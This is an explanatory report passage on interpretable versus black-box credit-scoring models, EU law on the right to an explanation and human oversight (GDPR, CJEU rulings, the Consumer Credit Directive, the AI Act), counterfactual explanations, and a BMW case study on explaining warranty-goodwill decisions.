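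The system can also show similar past cases, or a pattern that the model's predictions follow. For example, the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people in the data whose credit score was below 63 and whose card balances exceeded 73% of their limits. The team calls these patterns summaries because they hold for the model's predictions but do not describe how it calculates them.

### The explainable boosting machine

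*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* also lists the explainable boosting machine, a more flexible model of the same family. It is a generalized additive model, which means a sum of curves that each depend on one input, with added terms for a few pairs of inputs:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *p* is the probability of default, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, a scale on which the terms can be added. β₀ is a baseline, *f*ⱼ is the curve for input *j*, and *P* is a short list of pairs.

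To fit the model, the software divides each input into narrow ranges and starts with every curve flat at zero. It then fits a very small decision tree that uses only one input, such as card balance, to predict the model's remaining errors. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the card-balance curve and moves on to the next input. It cycles through all the inputs many times, often thousands. Because the steps are small, two correlated inputs tend to share an effect, whereas with large steps the model would attribute most of it to whichever input came first. The trees for card balance add up to one curve, which the software can draw. XGBoost also adds up many small trees, but each of its trees can combine several inputs, so the result does not reduce to one curve per input.

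The software then estimates how much a joint term for each pair of inputs would reduce the remaining errors. It keeps the most useful pairs and fits them in the same way. Each pair becomes a grid that a person can view as a colored map.

An applicant's score is the sum of the values at her position on each curve. In this invented example, her card balance is 80% of her limit, she missed a payment four months ago, and she has twelve years of credit history.

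| Term | Points now | Points if her balance were 30% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Card balance | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Recent missed payment | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Length of credit history | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pair: card balance and missed payment | +0.3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−0.6** | **−2.0** |
| **Risk of default** | **35%** | **12%** |

The total converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.6) = 0.35. Under the cut-offs of 5% and 25% from the first section, the bank would refuse her automatically, but with the lower balance it would send her application to a reviewer. The table supplies both the reasons for the refusal and a counterfactual, without a separate explanation method.

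The points can't be read as percentages because their effect depends on the applicant's starting risk. Adding 0.9 points raises a 12% risk to 25%, but an 18% risk to 35%. Pair terms also make the model harder to read, because the effect of card balance is split between a curve and a grid. In a model without pairs, an input's Shapley share, measured in points, is the applicant's value on the curve minus the reference applicant's.

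### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Readable terms also let experts find errors that accuracy figures do not reveal. Suppose, to take a well-known example, that a hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment works so well that fewer of them die than other patients. A model fitted to the hospital's records will learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. That prediction is correct for patients who continue to receive the treatment, but if the hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it could discharge people who badly need care.

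Testing the model on more of the hospital's records would not expose the problem, because they all contain the same pattern. In an additive model, asthma has its own term, and a doctor reviewing the terms would see that it is negative and know that something is wrong. The hospital could then set the term to zero, or to a positive value if its doctors can estimate the untreated risk, without changing the other terms. Deleting asthma from the data and refitting the model might not help, because the model could attribute the same effect to a related input, such as inhaler use.

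A monotonic constraint would also prevent the error, but only if someone had thought of asthma beforehand. Neither remedy shows how dangerous untreated asthma is, since the records contain few untreated patients. Doctors can also make mistakes when they edit a model, because they notice terms that contradict what they believe, and some of those terms may be true.

### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

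Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke and a member of its contest team, argues for transparent models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that important decisions about people should not rest on a black box with an explanation attached, and calls it a myth that transparent models must be less accurate. She writes that complex and simple models often differ little in performance when the inputs are meaningful and the data are well prepared. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from understanding the models, which helped the team find errors in the data.

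She also objects to post-hoc explanations in general. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader cannot tell which ones. LIME's poor results on complex models in Blattner and Spiess's tests give this argument some support. The argument applies less well to SHAP, which divides the model's own prediction among the inputs instead of building a substitute model. SHAP's weakness is that these shares leave out information, including how the inputs combine.

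Another of her arguments concerns facts that are not in the database, which are often the reason for having a reviewer. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and judges who do not know this cannot adjust for it properly. The loan officer in the first section had a similar problem when she found that the applicant's short job tenure meant little. With an additive model, she could see that tenure had added, say, 0.5 points and subtract them, which would lower the predicted risk from 12% to just under 8%.

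Complexity also makes clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If 1% of entries are wrong and errors are independent, about 73% of people will have at least one error. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offenses, performed about as well as COMPAS on data from a Florida county.

She suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate transparent model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. The weaker law seems easier to enforce, because a regulator would not have to prove that an equally accurate transparent model exists.

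### Objections to a general rule

Rudin gives several reasons why companies prefer black boxes. A firm that charges for each prediction could lose its business if anyone could copy the formula, and she sees policy as the only remedy. Transparent models can also take more skill and time to build. She answers that in high-stakes work an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model, which is plausible for a large bank but less so for a small lender with no analysts of its own.

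Some people defend secrecy because applicants could manipulate a published model. Rudin replies that a good credit model should reward only real improvements in creditworthiness, so trying to raise one's score would do no harm. This argument works for paying down debt but less well for inputs that only correlate with repayment, such as how often customers log in to the bank's app, because they can change those without becoming more likely to repay.

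A transparent model may also be too large for people to take in as a whole. Rudin cites the finding that a person can keep about seven things in mind at once. IBM's two rules fit within that limit, but the Duke model, with 23 inputs divided into ranges, does not. On the contest data, complexity added little accuracy, but a better ranking required a model too large to take in at a glance. Later sections cover experiments on whether reviewers decide better when they can see a model's reasons.

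Finally, Rudin's own evidence leaves a role for post-hoc explanations. She describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, a sign of which machine had taken it. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this. If so, people can use post-hoc explanations to find faults in a model, even if the explanations are too unreliable to justify a decision about one patient.

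### Transparent models against the newest black boxes

Rudin made her claim about accuracy in 2018, when boosted trees were the usual choice for data in tables. Tabular foundation models have since become a strong alternative. Developers train these neural networks on a very large number of tables. A user then supplies a table of past cases and a new case, and the network makes a prediction for the new case without further training.

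*TabTune* (2025), a paper on a software library for tabular foundation models, puts their typical advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost. The difference is likely between 0.010 and 0.047. TabPFN kept its lead when the data was distorted in eight ways, although in one case the lead was within chance. A big bank's loan records are a large, well-labeled dataset from a single field, and *TabTune* adds that boosted trees may still be preferable for such data because they are simpler and need less computing power.

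These comparisons are between black boxes, so they give only an indirect estimate of the accuracy lost by using a transparent model. On FICO's data, the additive models matched XGBoost. If a foundation model beat XGBoost by the usual 2 points there too, a lender using an additive model would give up about 2 points. But IBM put the best result on that data at about 74%, and the Duke model already reached 73.8%. The 23 inputs may not contain enough information for any model to do much better.

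Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, try to make the newer models easier to inspect. They replace the last step of the network so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i$$

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if past borrower *i* defaulted and 0 if not, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. A reviewer can list the borrowers with the largest weights and see how their loans turned out. The list is useful only if it is short, so the researchers use perplexity to measure how widely the weights are spread. Perplexity is 20 when 20 borrowers have equal weights and the rest have none. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed as well as existing foundation models.

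This makes only the final average readable. The network's earlier layers, which nobody can read, still determine which past borrowers count as similar. An American lender would also struggle to write a refusal notice from a list of similar borrowers, since the list does not identify any factors. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds structured steps in the computation of those earlier layers, but presents this as a step toward more interpretable models. Its introduction names regulatory compliance as a central concern when such models replace more transparent ones.

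A transparent model should lose more accuracy when single inputs mean little. The Duke team expected a small loss because FICO's inputs were already meaningful. In a photograph, the brightness of one pixel carries almost no information, so a sum of one-pixel curves would be nearly useless. A complex model builds its own features, such as edges and shapes, out of many pixels. The same applies to words in a letter. In tables, the loss should grow when several inputs matter only in combination. An explainable boosting machine can represent the joint effect of high debt and a missed payment, but if the danger arises only when the applicant's income has also just fallen, it needs a term for three inputs, which the standard model does not have.

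### What two points of AUC are worth

A difference in AUC is hard for a bank to interpret until it is converted into loans. Suppose 10,000 people each apply for a loan of 15,000 euros, and 1,000 of them would default if approved. The bank approves the 7,000 applicants with the lowest predicted risk. A black-box model has an AUC of 0.82, and a transparent model has an AUC of 0.80.

The AUC alone does not determine how many defaulters the bank approves, so the calculation needs an assumption about the scores. A common one is that the scores of repayers and defaulters follow two bell curves of equal width. If *d* is the distance between their centers in standard deviations, then

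$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives a *d* of 1.29 for the black box and 1.19 for the transparent model. For each model, one then finds the cut-off that approves exactly 7,000 people and counts the defaulters below it.

| How the bank ranks applicants | Defaulters among the 7,000 approved |
|---|---|
| At random | 700 |
| Transparent model, AUC 0.80 | 297 |
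| Black box, AUC 0.82 | 266 |

The black box avoids 31 defaults and approves 31 more people who repay. If the bank loses 9,000 euros on each default and earns 1,500 on each good loan, the difference is worth about 325,000 euros, or 0.3% of the 105 million lent. A large lender would not ignore that sum, but it has to weigh it against the cost of building, validating and explaining the black box. The result depends heavily on the loss per default and the share of applicants approved.

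On FICO's data, the Duke model's AUC was 0.006 higher than the best XGBoost version's. The same imaginary bank would have about nine fewer defaults with the transparent model, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### Accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding in finance

Banks also have to satisfy regulators and their own staff. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, mostly in Europe, and asked them to rank five criteria. The paper concludes that financial firms face a "trilemma" among accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding, with cost and speed as practical limits.

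The interviews do not establish a strict trilemma, in which a firm can have any two of accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding but never all three. The interviewees mostly described accuracy and compliance as conditions that a system must meet before anyone considers using it, and ease of understanding as what determines whether staff adopt it. Nothing in their accounts rules out a model that meets all three. The study is a preprint and includes no statistical analysis of the rankings because the sample was small and not random.

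Some interviewees described a conflict between regulation and complex models. Two said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black boxes, such as neural networks, in decision-making. Both work at the same bank, so this may reflect how their employer interprets the rules. One of them called accuracy a "solved problem" because the models his bank is allowed to use are stable and predictable.

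A developer at another bank gave the most favorable account of a black box, from a project in Asia. His team scored customers on unusual data such as app logins and use of cash machines. He reported that the bank's credit-card base grew by 40%, bringing in about $5 million in transactions. His figures do not separate the effect of the complex model from that of the new data, which an additive model could also have used. Evite and colleagues cite earlier research in which data of this kind, such as a customer's email provider, predicted default at least as well as credit-bureau scores.

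The same developer found that his business colleagues could not understand SHAP plots because they were used to regression coefficients. He had to sort the effects by hand into categories they recognized, such as "linear" and "inverse". The curves of an additive model would have shown them those shapes directly. His bank could have found out what the black box added by fitting an additive model to the same data and comparing the two. Rudin's weaker proposal would require only this comparison.

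## The European right to an explanation and the duty of human oversight

The European laws in this section require a lender to explain its decisions to customers whatever model it uses, but none requires the model to be transparent. From December 2027, they will also require the lender to have people who can interpret the system's output supervise it.

The customer's right to an explanation began with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained this right, because it mentions an explanation only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose rulings on EU law bind national courts, largely settled the matter in two cases about credit scores.

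### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A company may still make them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can then request human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision.

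A woman in Germany tested the limits of this rule after a lender refused her a loan following negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

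The CJEU (2023) ruled that a credit score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency, is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, nobody would have owed the applicant a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything and lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores.

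Under the ruling, a loan officer's signature on a refusal does not by itself take the score out of Article 22. The Court did not specify how often a lender must follow the score for the article to apply. The case concerned an outside agency, but a bank that scores its own applicants could face a similar argument about its reviewers. Its records of overrides would then be important evidence. Reviewers who approve 30 of every 100 applicants the model would refuse are clearly making their own decisions. If they approve only one, the bank would find this harder to show, although the low number might also mean that the model is seldom wrong.

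### An explanation for a ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency had told her that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the score it disclosed even suggested that her credit was very good.

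The agency supplied nothing more, and a court in Vienna had to work out what the agency owed CK. The court's expert proposed that the agency disclose her data, the formula, the value the formula assigned to each of her factors, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

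The CJEU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a model does not relieve the agency of this duty. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The ruling permits this kind of counterfactual explanation but does not require it.

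The ruling also bears on a disagreement among national courts. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court considered a global explanation enough, meaning disclosure of the weights a model gives to each factor across all cases. The CJEU has since held that the customer is entitled to an explanation of the result in her own case, so a global explanation alone is probably no longer enough.

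Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must now give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access in such cases, but the CJEU held that a country may not decide this in advance for every case. An authority that has the material could also compare the explanation with the model, which the customer cannot do.

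### What the credit directive and the AI Act add

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers more specific rights. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an essay on these laws, lists them: a borrower can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The rules apply from November 20, 2026.

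Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The directive's rights apply whenever the assessment involves such processing, as Górski points out. An applicant in the review band therefore has these rights even if a loan officer spent an hour on her file.

The directive in effect adds a second human decision after the refusal, and the system has to support it. The second reviewer needs the authority to reverse the refusal, the data as the model received them, the first reviewer's reasons, and a way to correct an input and run the model again. If the bank has since replaced the model, it needs the old version to show what a corrected input would have done.

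The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own model is both. In July 2026, the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027.

| Provision | Who must act | Who benefits | What it requires |
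|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a credit agency | Customer | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender | Customer | An explanation, human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a review |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits and help staff interpret its output |
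| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Reviewer | A design that lets the reviewer interpret the output, watch for overreliance, and disregard or override the output |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Reviewer and customer | Reviewers with the necessary training and authority, stored logs, and notice to customers that the system is in use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Customer | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

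Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers it. The literature has not settled this, since *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses a loan applicant as its example of someone with rights under Article 86. The directive does not cover home mortgages, so Article 86 might still matter for mortgage applicants.

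The reviewer and the customer need different things from the explanation layer. A warning that the model was trained on few applicants with foreign income, or the model's error rate near the cut-off, would help the reviewer decide whether to trust the score. The customer needs facts she can check and dispute. A bank that copies the reviewer's screen into a letter may therefore satisfy neither reader and may disclose more about its model than it has to.

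Articles 13 and 14 do not prescribe an explanation method or require a provider to show that reviewers decide better with the system than without it. Article 14 requires a design that lets reviewers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness may not be enough, since explanations increased overreliance in several experiments in the first section. A later section covers an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination, and another covers insurance reviewers who allegedly spent only seconds on each claim.

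### How a system finds a counterfactual

Since the CJEU has accepted counterfactuals as one way to explain a credit score, it matters how a lender produces them. As Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe, an algorithm usually looks for a changed version of the applicant's data that reverses the decision while staying as similar as possible to the original. For a bank that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, one can write this as

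$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x' \in A} \sum_j \frac{|x'_j - x_j|}{s_j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le 0.30$$

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *x′* is a changed version, and *f* is the model's predicted risk. The sum measures how far apart the two versions are. Dividing by *s*ⱼ, the typical variation of input *j* among applicants, lets us add changes in euros to changes in missed payments. *A* is the set of changes the bank allows the search to consider. It might exclude lowering the applicant's age.

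The applicant from the section on American refusals had high debt and a missed payment, and the model predicted a risk of 50%. Her predicted risk would fall to 20% with a clean payment record, or to 25% with the reference applicant's modest debt. Either change alone would get her approved.

Suppose the applicant's debt is 18,000 euros, the modest level is 8,000, and her risk falls by 2.5 percentage points for every 1,000 euros she cuts between those levels. Her risk reaches 30% at 10,000 euros, so she does not have to reduce her debt to 8,000. If missed payments typically vary by 0.5, removing one counts as a distance of 1/0.5 = 2. The distance for debt likewise depends on how much debt varies among the applicants the bank uses for comparison.

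| Smallest change that gets her approved | New risk | Distance if debts typically vary by 5,000 euros | Distance if they vary by 2,500 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt falls from 18,000 to 10,000 euros | 30% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Payment record has no missed payment | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The search returns the debt with the larger variation and the missed payment with the smaller one, even though the model and the applicant are the same. The bank's choice of scale determines what she hears, much as the choice of reference applicant determined the order of the SHAP reasons.

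The bank should therefore choose its explanation according to what the applicant wants to do. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which helps a person get a better decision in future, from contestability, which helps her get the past decision revoked. If the applicant missed the payment, she cannot undo it, and the advice about debt is more useful. If she paid on time and the credit agency made a mistake, she needs to hear about the missed payment. The bank does not know which is true when it writes the letter, so stating both is probably safest.

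Blattner and Spiess found that when a model has hundreds of inputs, a few realistic changes may not be enough to alter the decision. The search can still find an answer if the bank lets it change enough inputs, but few customers could use a list of fifteen changes.

A counterfactual also describes only one point, and people naturally read more into it. The applicant would assume that a debt of 9,000 euros is at least as good as 10,000, and that a small change in her salary in the meantime will not matter. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* shows that these assumptions can be false when the boundary between approval and refusal has a complicated shape, so she could pay off more than the bank suggested and still be refused. The paper proposes adding a card to the explanation that lists which conclusions hold for that model. A monotonic constraint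 on debt, like those in the Duke credit model, would guarantee her first assumption as long as her other data stay the same.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

The CJEU wrote in its press release on the Austrian case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König doubt that the usual methods can do this. They show that counterfactuals, LIME and similar methods can reveal an error among cases similar to the applicant's, but cannot establish that the decision in her own case was wrong.

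Their argument depends on two meanings of "wrong". A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if her data, properly assessed, did not justify refusing her under the bank's own cut-off. Among 100 applicants with a true default risk of 50%, about 50 would repay. A bank that refuses anyone with a default risk above 30% refuses all of them, so about 50 refusals are normatively incorrect although the bank has assessed everyone's data properly. An explanation of the model cannot be used to identify those 50 people, because the model does not distinguish them from the applicants who would default.

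Explanations also do not prove that the data were assessed badly. Suppose the applicant learns from a counterfactual that she would have been approved if she had earned just one euro more per month, with everything else the same. She can reasonably object that two people so alike should get the same decision. But her objection shows only that the model is probably wrong about one of them, and the bank could reply that it should have refused both.

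LIME has a similar weakness. It might indicate that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's chance of approval, which makes little sense. This suggests that the model's risk estimates are wrong for some applications similar to hers, but its estimate of her own risk could still be right, or too low.

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that would give a bank grounds to reverse a refusal by its own standards:

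- Incorrect data. If the missed payment was a clerical error, her predicted risk is really 20%, and the bank should approve her.
- Overruling evidence from outside the model. An example is the transfer from a subsidiary that the loan officer in the first section noticed.
- Conflicting models, which the researchers call predictive multiplicity. A bank may have several models with equally good support and use only one. If another of them would approve the applicant, the refusal depends on an arbitrary choice.

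The researchers argue that people already have legal rights to these forms of evidence under the GDPR. This is clearest for incorrect data, since the CJEU confirmed in the Austrian case that the right of access lets people check their data. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, borrowers can present overruling evidence when they state their view and ask for a review. Conflicting models are more difficult. Equally good models tend to disagree most about applicants near the cut-off, and a bank that reversed every refusal on which they disagreed would in practice lend to anyone whom at least one model accepts. A bank that has trained only one model also has no conflicting model to disclose.

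Explanations still have an important role because the result concerns only mistakes by the bank's own standards, and a customer may want to object to the standards themselves. If the explanation shows that her neighborhood counted against her, she can argue that the bank should not have used it, even if it predicts default well. The Consumer Credit Directive supports this argument because it requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other economic circumstances.

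Huang and Grote similarly consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. One counterfactual might mention two inputs out of hundreds, and the error could be in any of the others. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The applicant could ask what the model would have decided with a clean payment record, then with her employment counted from her first day at the subsidiary. She would choose what to test using knowledge of her own life, which the search algorithm lacks. Limiting the number of tests would make the model harder to copy or manipulate. The applicant would still have to prove that the corrected facts are true.

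*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues more broadly that no post-hoc explanation can support a real challenge, because it has no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. This is persuasive for LIME, where a customer who disputes the explanation is disputing a simplified substitute for the model. It is less persuasive for counterfactuals, because the bank can run the changed data through the actual model. The statement that the customer would have been approved is therefore true of that model, even though it does not describe how the model works.

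### "Regulatory fiction" and the case for justification

Górski argues that the technical explanations companies give customers create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with the duty to explain but the customer learns nothing she can use. He says that a customer who receives a table of weights is getting the output of a method that developers designed to find faults in their own models.

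Some of his evidence comes from earlier tests in which lawyers saw the output of explanation methods. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, and were unsure how to interpret passages that the software had marked as important. This supports his point about unfamiliar formats, but he cites no test with loan customers, who might find a short list of reasons easier to understand than a highlighted text.

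Górski proposes that the lender give the customer a justification, as a judge does. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, though nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain when she reached the verdict. If she relied on an expert, she cannot simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to cite a score as its only reason either. For the woman with the missed payment, a justification would presumably state the two facts against her, explain why they bear on repayment, cite the lending rules the bank applied, and tell her how to respond. Górski believes that the right to an explanation already requires this if courts interpret it broadly.

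A good justification can differ from the true reason for a decision. A bank could write a convincing letter about the applicant's debt when the model's output depended mainly on something else. Judges can also give reasons that did not drive their decisions, but those reasons have to support the verdict on their own, and a higher court can test whether they do. A lender's letter would get similar scrutiny only if the customer disputed it. The Austrian judgment offers some protection because it requires the company to explain the principles it "actually applied". A sound letter would therefore need an attribution or counterfactual that matches the model, and reasons why the factors it identifies justify the refusal.

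Górski suggests that language models could write such justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them consistent with the facts of the case. He acknowledges that these models can present false information as fact. In the study from the first section, the reasons language models gave on their own matched the credit model poorly, so the accuracy of the justifications would depend largely on the rules.

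The same judgment also weakens part of his criticism. The CJEU ruled that a formula does not count as an explanation, so a bank that sends a customer only equations is breaking the law, and the problem in that case is enforcement. His criticism applies better to a counterfactual that is accurate and easy to read but does not help the customer dispute anything. *An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and calls rights to explanation reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning do not match. If that is correct, better wording will not solve the problem, but a model made of readable terms, such as the additive models in the previous section, should reduce it.

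### Research that does not connect law and method

Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber systematically reviewed research meant to connect the law with explainable AI and, according to SmarterArticles, found that most of it fails to do so. A company lawyer and an engineer who read this literature may therefore still not know whether, for example, SHAP with a certain reference group satisfies the Consumer Credit Directive.

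*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to connect the AI Act's requirements to the properties of explanation methods. A legal expert on the team grouped the properties of explanations into requirements, according to factors such as who receives the explanation and whether it covers one output or the whole system. The researchers then judged whether each requirement makes properties such as fidelity and robustness mandatory, desirable or neither, and ranked methods accordingly. The ranking can help a company rule out unsuitable methods, but it rests on the researchers' own reading of the Act, and a court could read it differently. The ranking also rates methods in general, although a method's fidelity can depend on the model, as LIME's did in Blattner and Spiess's tests.

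*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, defends the AI Act's right to explanation as essential for accountability, enforcement and redress. Explanations may be most useful for enforcement. A customer who learns from a lender's letter that her postcode counted against her has a weak case on her own, because she cannot see how the model treats others. A consumer group with 500 such letters from the same lender could show a pattern and take it to an authority, which can demand access to the model.

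## Building an explanation layer with business experts at BMW

*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers from LMU Munich and BMW added an explanation layer to a model that assesses requests for BMW to pay for repairs after the warranty has expired. They built the layer with the help of the people who would use it. No law requires a carmaker to explain why it refuses such a request, but BMW needed explanations because its staff were reluctant to rely on a model they could not inspect.

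### Paying for repairs out of goodwill

The manufacturer must legally fix defects during the warranty period. Afterwards, it may pay part of the repair bill to keep a customer loyal, which the industry calls goodwill. The dealer sends in a request on the customer's behalf, and a reviewer, called an assessor at BMW, chooses what percentage to pay, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. In an earlier study of 688,879 requests, fixed rules could settle 51% and assessors had to examine the rest.

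The model combines many decision trees and was trained on the assessors' past decisions. Nobody can say whether those decisions were right. If BMW pays 40% and the customer buys another brand next time, no one knows whether paying 70% would have kept him. The model's accuracy therefore measures how often it agrees with earlier assessors, and an assessor who rejects a recommendation is partly disagreeing with how colleagues have usually decided.

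Because of the risk of bad decisions, the researchers designed the system to advise assessors instead of replacing them. The assessor and the model judge each request separately, and if their judgments differ, the assessor reads the explanation and decides whether to change the figure.

### Who needs an explanation, and of what

The researchers began by listing everyone with a stake in the system, using their own knowledge of the business and group discussions with representatives.

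| Who | What they decide or check | Relation to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | The percentage BMW pays on one request | Use it |
| Business specialists at headquarters | The worldwide goodwill strategy | Check it |
| Business specialists at national sales companies | The guidelines for one market and the work of its assessors | Check it |
| Internal auditors | Whether decisions follow the strategy and guidelines | Check it |
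| Quality managers | Whether the process is fair, efficient and affordable | Check it |
| IT specialists | How to build, run and maintain the model | Build it |

They then surveyed 36 people in the one market where BMW planned to introduce the system: 16 who would use the model, 8 who would check it and 12 who build it. Team leaders had helped revise the questions so that people without technical training could follow them. Participants read a plain description of each kind of explanation, with examples, and rated how useful that kind would be on a five-point scale.

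The typical answer was "agree" for almost every method, including rules, typical past cases and counterfactuals. Only local feature attribution scored higher, with a median of "strongly agree" among the people who build or check the model. The assessors gave it the same median as every other method, so it was chosen mainly because of ratings from people who do not decide requests. Haas and colleagues suspect that many participants did not fully understand how the methods differed.

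The answers still contradicted some of the researchers' assumptions. The researchers had expected people to favor rules because BMW already used a rule system, but that system was about ten years old and had become too complicated to follow. They had also expected managers and auditors to want a global explanation of the model, but these groups too preferred to look at single cases. As a result, every group got the same kind of explanation, although the process was meant to match explanations to different groups.

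### From SHAP values to a short text

The model has 26 inputs, such as the car's age, its mileage and the expected repair costs. The researchers used SHAP, with the average recommendation as the reference, and tried four ways of showing the result. Two were diagrams in which bars or a line showed how far each input moved the percentage. The third was a list of the strongest reasons for and against a payment. The fourth added the dealer's request to the list, so the assessor could read the reasons as arguments for or against that request.

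In a second survey, 23 people chose their favorite explanation. About half of them, and nearly two thirds of the assessors, picked the text that included the dealer's request. The researchers call this preference very strong, but with so few participants, the true share among all staff could be from 31% to 69%. A share of 25% would mean no preference. The text leaves out how much each input counted. Assessors may have preferred it because they could read it without training. One reason for considering text was that staff could repeat it to a customer.

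Calculating an explanation takes about 25 seconds and up to 10 gigabytes of memory. This causes no delay because requests usually wait before an assessor opens them. A separate service calculates the SHAP values in the meantime and stores them in a database. Assessors can look up the explanation for a pending request, and auditors and business specialists can look up old explanations.

### Testing the explanations and asking the staff

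The researchers slightly changed the inputs of 100 requests, for example the mileage by up to 100 and the car's age by up to a month, to test whether the explanations would change. The recommendations almost never changed. The two most important inputs stayed the same in at least 96% of cases, but the top five changed in about half. An assessor who compares two nearly identical requests can therefore rely on the first two reasons but should not give much weight to the fourth or fifth.

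They also ran a deletion test on 578 requests, replacing the inputs with random values in order of importance. The model's error rose sharply after the first replacement and kept rising until it leveled off. This is only weak support for SHAP, since unrelated explanations can also pass such tests.

In the second survey, participants also agreed that the explanation increased their trust, let them finish their task faster, and would lead them to follow the recommendation. The last effect is not clearly good, because staff may also follow wrong recommendations. Haas and colleagues mention this danger and suggest monitoring whether assessors begin to accept or reject nearly everything.

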